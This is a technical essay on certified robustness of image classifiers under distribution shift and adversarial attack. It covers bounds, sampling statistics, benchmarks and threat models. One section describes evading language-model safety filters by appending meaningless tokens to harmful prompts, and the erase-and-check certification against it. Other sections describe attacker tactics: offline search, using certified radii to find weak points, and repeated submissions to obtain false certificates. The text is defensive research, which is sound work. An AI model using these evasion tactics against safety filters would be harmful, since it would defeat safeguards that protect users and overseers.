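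Campi and colleagues tested how loose their bound was on a simple geometric problem. They drew 500 random points in a disk of radius 1, enclosed them in the smallest convex shape, and counted a new point as an error if it fell outside. For a shift that moves points by 0.001 on average, the bound on the error rate was 20.9%. The most harmful shift they constructed produced an error rate of 11.8%, so the bound was less than twice that rate.

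### When some inputs come from elsewhere

Total variation measures a different kind of shift, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the originals in deployment come from a distribution within total variation t of the test distribution, the probability of drawing an uncertified or misclassified original rises by at most t, so the bound becomes 1 − A(r) + t.

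For example, suppose 5% of deployed photographs come from a new camera and the other 95% follow the test distribution. Then t is at most 0.05, and the bound rises from 51% to 56%. An evaluator who knows that the shift has this form can get a tighter bound of about 53.5% by counting every photograph from the new camera as an error and applying the certified risk only to the rest.

The Markov and total-variation bounds both pair deployed inputs with draws from the test distribution and add the share of pairs that are too far apart. The Lévy–Prokhorov model of shift makes this structure explicit by letting most inputs move a short distance and a small share move anywhere. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives guarantees under this model for prediction sets and similar uncertainty estimates.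 These guarantees also require a known limit on how far the test distribution has shifted.

### Why nobody usually knows the size of the shift

Natural shifts rarely produce pairs of original and shifted inputs. A photograph taken in a new city, for example, has no original in the test set, so nobody can measure how far it is from one.

The distance between two distributions is hard to estimate from two sets of images. In d dimensions, the estimated average distance (Wasserstein-1) between two samples of n images from the *same* distribution shrinks only at a rate of about n^(−1/d). With 20 dimensions, halving it takes about a million times as many images. Total variation is even harder to estimate, because two collections of photographs normally have no image in common, which makes their observed total variation 1 even if they come from the same source.

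It is much easier to show that a shift is too large for the bound. If a second classifier can tell deployed images from test images with 90% accuracy on a balanced set, t is at least 0.8. Average brightness gives a similar check on ρ. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. If deployed photographs are brighter by an average of one step out of 255, then ρ is at least 1.5 under the ℓ2 norm, however the images are paired. That is at least three times the radius of 0.5, so the Markov bound exceeds 100% even though nobody would notice the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, brightening every pixel by one step moves the image by only 1/255, which a certificate at 2/255 covers.

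### Certificates for average shifts

Kumar and colleagues certify accuracy under an average shift without certifying individual images. Their system adds random noise to each input and classifies that single noisy copy. If two inputs are close together, the distributions of their noisy copies overlap, so the chances of a correct answer must be similar. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, these chances differ by at most

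ψ(s) = erf(s/(2√2σ))

for inputs at ℓ2 distance s, where erf is the error function. Because ψ is concave, its average over all pairs is at most ψ of the average distance. Accuracy can therefore fall by at most ψ(ρ).

With σ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.05, accuracy falls by at most 8 percentage points. If the network labelled 60% of single noisy copies correctly, the error rate after the shift would be at most 48%, compared with 61% in the Markov example. The guarantee covers only the system's overall accuracy, and the system may label the same photograph differently on two occasions.

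Kumar and colleagues also replace pixel distance with distances suited to natural changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. A change in colour balance that alters nearly every pixel can then count as a small shift. For hue, they use noise that is unaffected by rotating the hue, so every rotated version of a photograph produces the same distribution of noisy copies, and the certified accuracy is the same for any hue shift. A related method for colour shifts picks one colour channel at random and gave a constant certified accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10.

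These certificates apply only if the deployed images are recoloured draws from the test distribution. A photograph of a different car on a different road is infinitely far from the original under such a distance. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that preset distances may not suit more complex shifts, such as changes in weather patterns, user preferences and facial expressions.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead uses a verifier to bound how quickly the loss can change as the input moves, and multiplies this rate by the average movement to bound the increase in average loss. The method assumes that the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Kumar and colleagues had objected to an earlier bound of this type because the rate becomes extremely large for deep networks. With a rate of 10, an average movement of 0.05 already adds 0.5 to the bound on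 average loss. Both approaches still need a value for ρ.

An evaluator who can collect labelled inputs from the deployed system can run the verifier on a random sample of them and compute an ordinary confidence interval, without needing ρ or t. The interval applies to the period and place of sampling, so a system whose inputs change over time needs new samples.

### Ten thousand frames from a hundred clips

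Samples from a deployed system are often dependent. Suppose an evaluator certifies 10,000 video frames, 100 from each of 100 independent clips. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the verifier tends to certify many frames of a clip or few of them. If the results of two frames from the same clip have correlation c, and each clip supplies m frames, the variance of the score is larger than the binomial formula predicts by a factor of

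1 + (m − 1)c.

With m = 100 and c = 0.5, the factor is 50.5. The 10,000 frames then carry as much information as about 198 independent frames (10,000/50.5), which is the effective sample size. The table shows how this size grows with the number of frames per clip, and gives the 95% half-width for a score of 64%.

| Frames from each of 100 clips | Frames verified | Effective sample size | Half-width, in points |
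|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 200 | 133 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 198 | 6.7 |

Treating all 10,000 frames as independent would give a half-width of 0.9 points. More frames per clip could never raise the effective sample size above 200, so precision beyond that limit requires more clips. Verifying ten frames per clip is nearly as informative as verifying a hundred and takes a tenth of the computing time.

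The evaluator can compute an interval without knowing the correlation. If all clips supply the same number of frames, the score is the mean of 100 clip averages, and the usual formula for a mean applies to those averages. Hoeffding's inequality with n = 100 also applies and gives a more conservative half-width of 13.6 points. Clips from the same camera or day may also be related, in which case the evaluator should average by camera or day instead.

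Repeated noise draws on the same test image are also not independent evidence about new images. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 samples for a certificate, but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images. If they drew the samples from those images, a binomial confidence limit that treats all the samples as independent is too tight for a claim about new images.

Dependence also changes what an error rate means in use. A system that fails on 36% of frames could fail on scattered frames in every clip or on every frame in about a third of the clips. A driver-assistance system might recover from a single bad frame but not from a whole bad clip, so the evaluator should report the spread of the clip averages as well as the overall score.

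### Weak classes and other subgroups

A certified accuracy of 64% on CIFAR-10 could come from nine classes at 68% and one at 28%. The overall bound would still hold for a deployment with the same mix of classes, but it would badly mislead anyone who mainly needs the weakest class.

Each class has 1,000 test images, so its 95% interval extends about 3 points either way at a score of 64%. This is precise enough to identify a class that scores 28%. To name the weakest class after looking at all ten, the evaluator should use intervals that hold jointly for all ten, which extend about 4.3 points either way. A group that makes up 1% of 10,000 images has only 100 members, so its interval extends about 9 points either way. Cohen and colleagues' 500 ImageNet images cannot represent all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

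An evaluator can also use class scores to calculate certified accuracy for a deployment with a different but known mix of classes. Suppose the weak class makes up 40% of deployed inputs instead of 10%, while the images within each class follow the same distribution as before. Certified accuracy in use is then 0.4 × 28% + 0.6 × 68%, or 52%. The total-variation bound, which assumes the worst case for a shift of this size (t = 0.3), guarantees only 34%.

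*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) extends distributional guarantees to fairness between groups. It certifies that a classifier meets a fairness criterion under every shift within a Wasserstein ball around the observed data. The user still has to choose the size of the ball.

### When a small change alters the true label

All these bounds assume that a deployed input has the same true label as its partner in the test distribution. This assumption is hard to dispute for a change of 2/255 in each pixel of a photograph, but doubtful at the larger radii that researchers use for handwritten digits. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be certified correct at that radius on two digits of different classes.

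*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) shows that a perturbation can change an image's true class, as judged by human labellers, even within the radius at which a classifier is provably robust. The certificate then guarantees the wrong answer. For example, the classifier must still label an image a 3 after a change that makes people see an 8.

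Pydi and Jog (2022) note in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that published definitions of adversarial risk differ subtly and that some are not mathematically rigorous. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) contrasts two definitions. "Constant-in-the-ball" risk compares the prediction on a perturbed input with the original input's label, while "exact-in-the-ball" risk compares it with the perturbed input's own true label. The difference matters for claims about deployment because certified risk bounds constant-in-the-ball risk, whereas mistakes in use are exact-in-the-ball errors. Even a classifier that labels every input correctly, and so has zero exact-in-the-ball risk, can have positive constant-in-the-ball risk.

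If a share λ of deployed inputs have a different true label from the original inputs they are paired with, the bound on the error rate rises by at most λ. An evaluator can estimate λ by showing people pairs of original and changed inputs. If nobody sees a changed label in 299 random pairs, λ is below 1% with 95% confidence. The pairs have to represent the changes that occur in use, so a test with random noise would provide little evidence about changes that an attacker designs.

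### Robust accuracy under natural shift

Theory rarely gives a usable bound for natural shifts, so measurements matter more. The largest set is from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), who tested 706 models for *OODRobustBench*. They attacked each model on ordinary test images and on images from 23 shifted sources, including replications of the test sets, photographs from other collections, and 15 types of corruption such as fog and blur. The attack they used is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack and gives similar results.

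Accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, 20 points for CIFAR-10 models trained for the ℓ2 norm, and 27 points on ImageNet. In the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group, fog lowered it by an average of 30 points and a change in contrast lowered it by 32. The table shows three of the CIFAR-10 models, with shifted scores averaged over the natural and corrupted sources.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, original images | Ordinary accuracy, shifted images | Accuracy under attack, original images | Accuracy under attack, shifted images |
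|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust on original images (BDM) | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| HAT | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% |
| FBF | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that gains in robustness bring diminishing returns under shift, because more robust models lose more points. In their table, BDM loses 26 points of accuracy under attack and FBF loses 18, but BDM keeps a larger share of its original accuracy under attack (63%, compared with 58% for FBF). The returns look worse in points than in proportions because a model that starts with higher accuracy can lose more points.

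Averages can also hide failures on particular shifts. The HAT model's accuracy under attack fell by 46 points when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with 9 points for the average model. No one could have predicted this from its score on the original images.

How misleading a test-set score is depends on whether anyone attacks the deployed system. For all twenty CIFAR-10 models in Li and colleagues' main comparison, average ordinary accuracy on shifted images was higher than accuracy under attack on the original images (76.0% and 70.7% for BDM). The robust score therefore happened to be a cautious estimate of average performance without an attacker, although most of these shifts move images much further than 8/255 and no theorem applies. The same score was far too optimistic for a system that faces both a natural shift and an attacker.

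For most shifts, robust accuracy on the original images predicts robust accuracy on the shifted images well. A straight line usually explains more than 90% of the variation between models, so the models rank in largely the same order on both. The fit is weaker for noise, fog and contrast, and the models that depart from the line are mostly the best ones. Li and colleagues extend the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on the original images and predict that its robust accuracy would be only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the data, since the best CIFAR-10 model in the comparison had a robust accuracy of 70.7% on the original images, and a model trained with a new method could depart from the trend.

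*CNS-Bench* (2025) measures accuracy without attacks as image conditions change gradually. Accuracy on the original images again correlated with accuracy on the shifted images. Larger models did better on the shifted images, but their higher accuracy on the original images explained the improvement.

Accuracy under attack on the shifted images is an upper limit on certified accuracy, which these studies do not measure. If the shift reduced certified networks' accuracy under attack as much as it does for the average CIFAR-10 model, a network with 68% accuracy under attack would fall to 50%, and its certified accuracy on the shifted images could be at most 50%. Networks with certified training might lose more or less, so an evaluator has to run the verifier on shifted images to measure their certified accuracy there.

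### Certified filters for language models

A certified score for a language-model safety filter raises the same question of what population the test inputs represent. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, consider an attacker who adds meaningless text to a harmful request so that a filter fails to detect it. Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full prompt and on shortened versions. In the simplest case, it removes up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) from the end, one at a time, and flags the prompt if the filter classifies any of these versions as harmful.

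If the filter recognises a harmful prompt and an attacker appends at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt, so the procedure also flags the attacked prompt. The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on unattacked harmful prompts, and measuring it requires no attacks. The rate was 92% on 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public list, with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. It was 100% on 120 prompts from the same list with DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues had trained for the task.

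Kumar and colleagues state the theorem for a "distribution (or dataset)" of harmful prompts, and the meaning of Llama 2's 92% detection rate depends on which of the two is used. For a dataset, the rate describes only the 520 prompts on the list. Because Llama 2's answers vary from run to run, Kumar and colleagues averaged over 60,000 draws from the list, which puts the error below one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. Each prompt appears about 115 times in those draws, so this error bound covers the randomness in the filter's answers but not the choice of prompts. If the 520 prompts were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% interval for the detection rate in that population would run from about 89% to 94%. Under the same assumption, DistilBERT's detection of all 120 prompts would be compatible with missing up to 2.5% of the population.

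But it is hard to identify such a population. AdvBench is a list that researchers assembled for testing attacks, not a random sample of what people send to a deployed system. DistilBERT's training and validation data included the other 400 prompts on the list, so its perfect score measures how well it recognises more prompts from the same source. Real users may write longer requests, use other languages, or spread a request over several messages. The certificate also does not cover attacks that reword a request without adding anything to it.

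The score on harmless prompts needs the same scrutiny, because a filter that flagged everything would have a certified detection rate of 100%. With up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 version let through 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. These prompts came from ChatGPT, so they may not represent ordinary traffic either. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a 2% false-alarm rate produces about 20 false alarms for every harmful prompt the filter catches.

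The theorem works with any filter, so a developer could replace these older models with a newer one and measure the detection rate again. For a claim about deployment, the test prompts should be a random sample of the harmful prompts that the system receives. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 500,000 random prompts to find 500 harmful ones. Finding them with another filter would save most of this work, but the sample would leave out the prompts that filters tend to miss.

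## When an attacker chooses the input, and when certificates are checked in use

The bound on errors in deployment does not hold against an attacker who chooses the original image as well as the perturbation. Such an attacker can submit a photograph that the classifier already mislabels, without changing a pixel. Certified accuracy is an average over inputs, so it does not limit how often this attack succeeds.

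### From a random input to a chosen one

Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 64.41% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. An attacker who receives one random image and can perturb it within that radius succeeds with probability at most about 36%. If the attacker can pick from k random images, the probability that at least one of them is uncertified (or mislabelled) is

1 − 0.6441^k,

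which is 89% for five images and 99% for ten. Even at 99% certified accuracy, 299 random images would include an uncertified one with probability 95%.

Not every uncertified image is vulnerable, but counting only known failures (ordinary errors and successful attacks) makes little difference for this network. Known failures make up 32.3% of the test images, so the probability that five random images include at least one is 86%. The difference is larger for the network that Mao and colleagues trained only on attacked images. Its certified accuracy is close to zero, so five random images almost always include an uncertified one, but the probability that they include a known failure is 80%.

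An attacker with a copy of the network can test thousands of images offline and submit only one that works, rather than drawing one at random. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that certified radii can guide this search, because they show where no adversarial example exists. They recommend giving only trusted users access to the radii. That restriction helps only if the attacker has no copy of the network, since anyone with a copy can compute them.

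### Which attackers are realistic

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by what they may submit and whether they choose the starting input.

| What the attacker may submit | Who picks the starting input? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change that no human can notice | Not the attacker | They found no convincing one |
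| Any change that preserves the content | Not the attacker | Illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks like a real input | The attacker | Disguising any member of a banned group to pass a face-recognition camera |
| Anything that carries a required payload | The attacker | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | The attacker | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may make only a change with a small norm. These rules are closest to the top row of the table. In the other cases, attackers can make changes far outside the usual perturbation sets. A pirate can crop the video or film a television screen, and someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

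Gilmer and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits that had withstood many attacks at ℓ∞ radius 0.3. Its accuracy fell to zero when they changed only the background pixels, by as much as they liked. They also drew random lines across the digits and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. The digits remained readable in both cases.

A certificate can also use a different norm from the one that limits the attacker. Cullen and colleagues derive how much protection it still gives in that case. For an image with d pixel values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to size r/√d. At the standard ImageNet size, a radius of 0.5 therefore covers changing every pixel value by up to about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale.

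Gilmer and colleagues also propose a simple check on any claimed defence, the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified samples until the classifier mislabels one. Defences that lower ordinary accuracy, as certified training usually does, make this attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume a system becomes less secure when its ordinary error rises.

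Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this argument in his own section. He thinks the trade-off should depend on how often an attacker is present. In a comparison the paper reproduces, one robustly trained model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

### When an attacker can try again

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argues that lower error rates offer little protection against an attacker who can repeat a success. If a classifier mislabels a share q of ordinary inputs, an attacker needs on average 1/q random tries to find a mistake, which is 50 tries for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 2% error. If the classifier is deterministic, resubmitting the misclassified image produces the same error every time, so about 99.5% of 10,000 submissions result in errors. Keeping this figure to 5% would require an ordinary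 error rate of roughly one in 10,000. Goodfellow includes certified defences in this criticism and proposes models that keep changing after deployment, though he offers only simple illustrations of how they might work.

The error rate matters more when failed attempts are costly. Goodfellow gives the example of someone who wears patterned glasses to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance and risks arrest at every attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and each failure leads to arrest with probability c. The chance of getting in before being arrested is

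q/(q + (1 − q)c).

With q = 5%, this probability is 5% if every failure leads to arrest, 34% if one in ten does, and 84% if one in a hundred does. A low certified risk can deter this attacker if the changes stay within the certified radius and the attacker cannot choose a face that is easy to disguise. It offers little protection if the attacker can buy the same system and practise at home, or upload fake images from anonymous accounts until one passes a detector.

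### A certificate without a label

Certified accuracy uses the true labels of test images, but a system in use does not have true labels for its inputs. It can still run a verifier on each input and answer only when the verifier certifies that the prediction is stable within radius r. Cullen and colleagues stress that such a certificate does not show whether the prediction is correct or whether someone has already tampered with the input. An adversarial example can also be certified if it lies well inside the region where the model predicts the wrong label.

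The same applies to Zhang and Frank's certificates for a digit's rotation angle. They centre each certificate on the model's own prediction, so it can be computed without knowing the true angle, but a stable prediction could still be wrong by 40 degrees.

An evaluator can measure how often stable predictions are wrong on labelled test inputs:

error rate among stable predictions = P(label wrong | certificate at r).

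Suppose a verifier certifies the predictions for 7,000 of 10,000 test images, and 559 of these predictions are wrong. The error rate among certified predictions is 559/7,000, or 8.0%, with a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit of 8.5%. The other 6,441 certified predictions are correct, so certified accuracy is 64.41%. The certified risk is the remaining 35.59%, made up of the 30% of inputs on which the system declines to answer and the 5.59% on which it gives a stable wrong answer. These outcomes may have very different consequences, so an evaluator should report both percentages.

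### The system sees only the perturbed input

The original input may have a certificate that the perturbed one lacks. Suppose the original is correctly classified and lies 1.5 units from the nearest input with a different label, so it has a certificate at r = 1. An attacker moves it one unit towards that input. The classifier still gives the right label, as the certificate guarantees, but the perturbed input is 0.5 units from an input with a different label, so a system that requires a certificate at r = 1 declines to answer.

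To guarantee an answer after any perturbation of size up to r, the original input needs a radius of 2r, because every point within r of the perturbed input is within 2r of the original. If the label is constant over that larger region, a complete verifier with enough time will certify the perturbed input at radius r. If a different label lies closer than 2r, the attacker can move the input towards it until it is less than r away, and the perturbed input can then no longer be certified at that radius.

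An incomplete verifier may fail to certify the perturbed input even if it certified the original at radius 2r. This cannot happen with plain interval bounds, because they never widen when the input ranges shrink.

For randomized smoothing, Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that implies the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the winning label's probability under noise, can fall by at most the distance the input moves. An original with radius 2r therefore still has a radius of at least r after a perturbation of size r. With σ = 1 and r = 1, a radius of 2r requires p to be at least 97.7% at the original, and p is then at least 84.1% after the perturbation. A radius of 2r is sufficient but not always necessary, because p may fall less for a particular network. The system also has to estimate p from a sample, so with 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the original needs about 0.03σ of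 extra radius to make an answer almost certain.

The system answers less often, but it is protected against wrong answers caused by perturbations of size at most r. If it answers on a perturbed input, the classifier's label is constant within r of that input. When the perturbation is no larger than r, this region includes the original input, so the classifier would have given the same answer without the attack. The attacker can still prevent the system from answering.

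In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) extends this protection to perturbations of size 2r for originals that are correctly classified and certified at r. The point halfway between the original and the perturbed input is within r of both. If both are certified at r, each must have the same label as the halfway point, so they have the same label as each other. Tramèr traces this use of certificates to a 2018 paper by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter.

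The table shows the trade-off for Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 1.00. It compares always answering with answering only when there is a certificate at radius 1.0, and gives the share of test images for which each guarantee holds, ignoring sampling error and the small chance of a false certificate.

| Largest ℓ2 perturbation | Right answer guaranteed: always answers | Right answer guaranteed: certificate required | Wrong answer ruled out: always answers | Wrong answer ruled out: certificate required |
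|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 33% | 44% | 44% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 19% | 33% | 44% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 12% | 19% | 33% |

Requiring a certificate makes sense if someone else can handle the inputs on which the system declines to answer, and if there is time to compute the certificate. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image, which is too slow for most live systems.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that any detector robust to perturbations of size 2r yields a classifier robust at r, though that classifier may be impractically slow. He used this to check published claims about detecting adversarial examples. For 12 of 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, and other researchers later broke many of these detectors. Certified results matched the theory much better. One CIFAR-10 classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at radius 4/255,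 which implies a detector with 39% at 8/255. The certified detector he compared it with reached 37%.

### Why the error rate can rise under attack

The 8.0% error rate among stable predictions was measured on unperturbed images. An attacker who cannot change any answer can still raise that rate by changing which inputs receive an answer.

Suppose the classifier in that example labels 8,000 of the 10,000 images correctly, and the verifier certifies 4,000 of those at 2r. An attacker limited to r might remove the certificates from the other 2,441 correct stable predictions. If the 559 incorrect stable predictions stay certified, the error rate rises to 559/4,559, or 12.3%. The attacker might also move the remaining 1,441 mislabelled images to points where the wrong label is stable. The system would then give 2,000 wrong answers and 4,000 right ones, an error rate of 33%.

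No attacker limited to r can do worse on these images. Let M be the share of originals that the classifier mislabels and S the share that it labels correctly and that keep their certificates after every perturbation within r. Wrong answers can come only from M, and the system always answers correctly on S, so

error rate among answers under attack ≤ M/(M + S).

With a complete verifier or interval bounds, the share certified at 2r can replace S, so readers can calculate this limit if an evaluator reports ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy at 2r. The limit still assumes that the original images are drawn at random. About one unperturbed test image in 18 receives a stable wrong answer, and an attacker who finds such an image can submit it every time.

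Cullen and colleagues argue that, for a system in use, only the absence of a certificate currently provides reliable information. This seems too strong when the perturbation has a known limit, because a certificate then shows that the attacker has not changed the answer. Their warning about "security theater" applies when users take a certificate as evidence that the answer is right or that the input is genuine.

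### Per input, on average and over many attempts

The table shows which promises survive when the attacker also chooses the original. It assumes sound certificates and perturbations of at most r.

| Promise | Random original | Original chosen by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| For one original with a correct label and a certificate at r | The classifier's label stays right | The same |
| For one answer with a certificate but no known label | The attack has not changed the answer, which may be wrong | The same, but the attacker may have picked an original with a wrong answer |
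| On average | The error rate is at most the certified risk | No bound |
| Over k attempts, each with a new original | The chance of any error is at most k times the certified risk | No bound |

A deterministic certificate covers every perturbation within r, so an attacker gains nothing by trying a million of them on the same certified original. The guarantee based on average risk weakens quickly when each attempt uses a new original. With a certified risk of 36%, the bound in the last row exceeds 100% after three attempts. Keeping the chance of any error below 1% over 1,000 attempts would require a certified risk of one in 100,000. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 test inputs with no failures.

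With randomized smoothing, an attacker can also obtain false certificates by submitting the same input repeatedly if the system draws fresh noise each time. At α = 0.001, a million submissions could produce up to 1,000 false certificates on average. Lowering α to one in 100 million reduces that average to at most 0.01. With 100,000 noisy copies, this change reduces the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.56σ.
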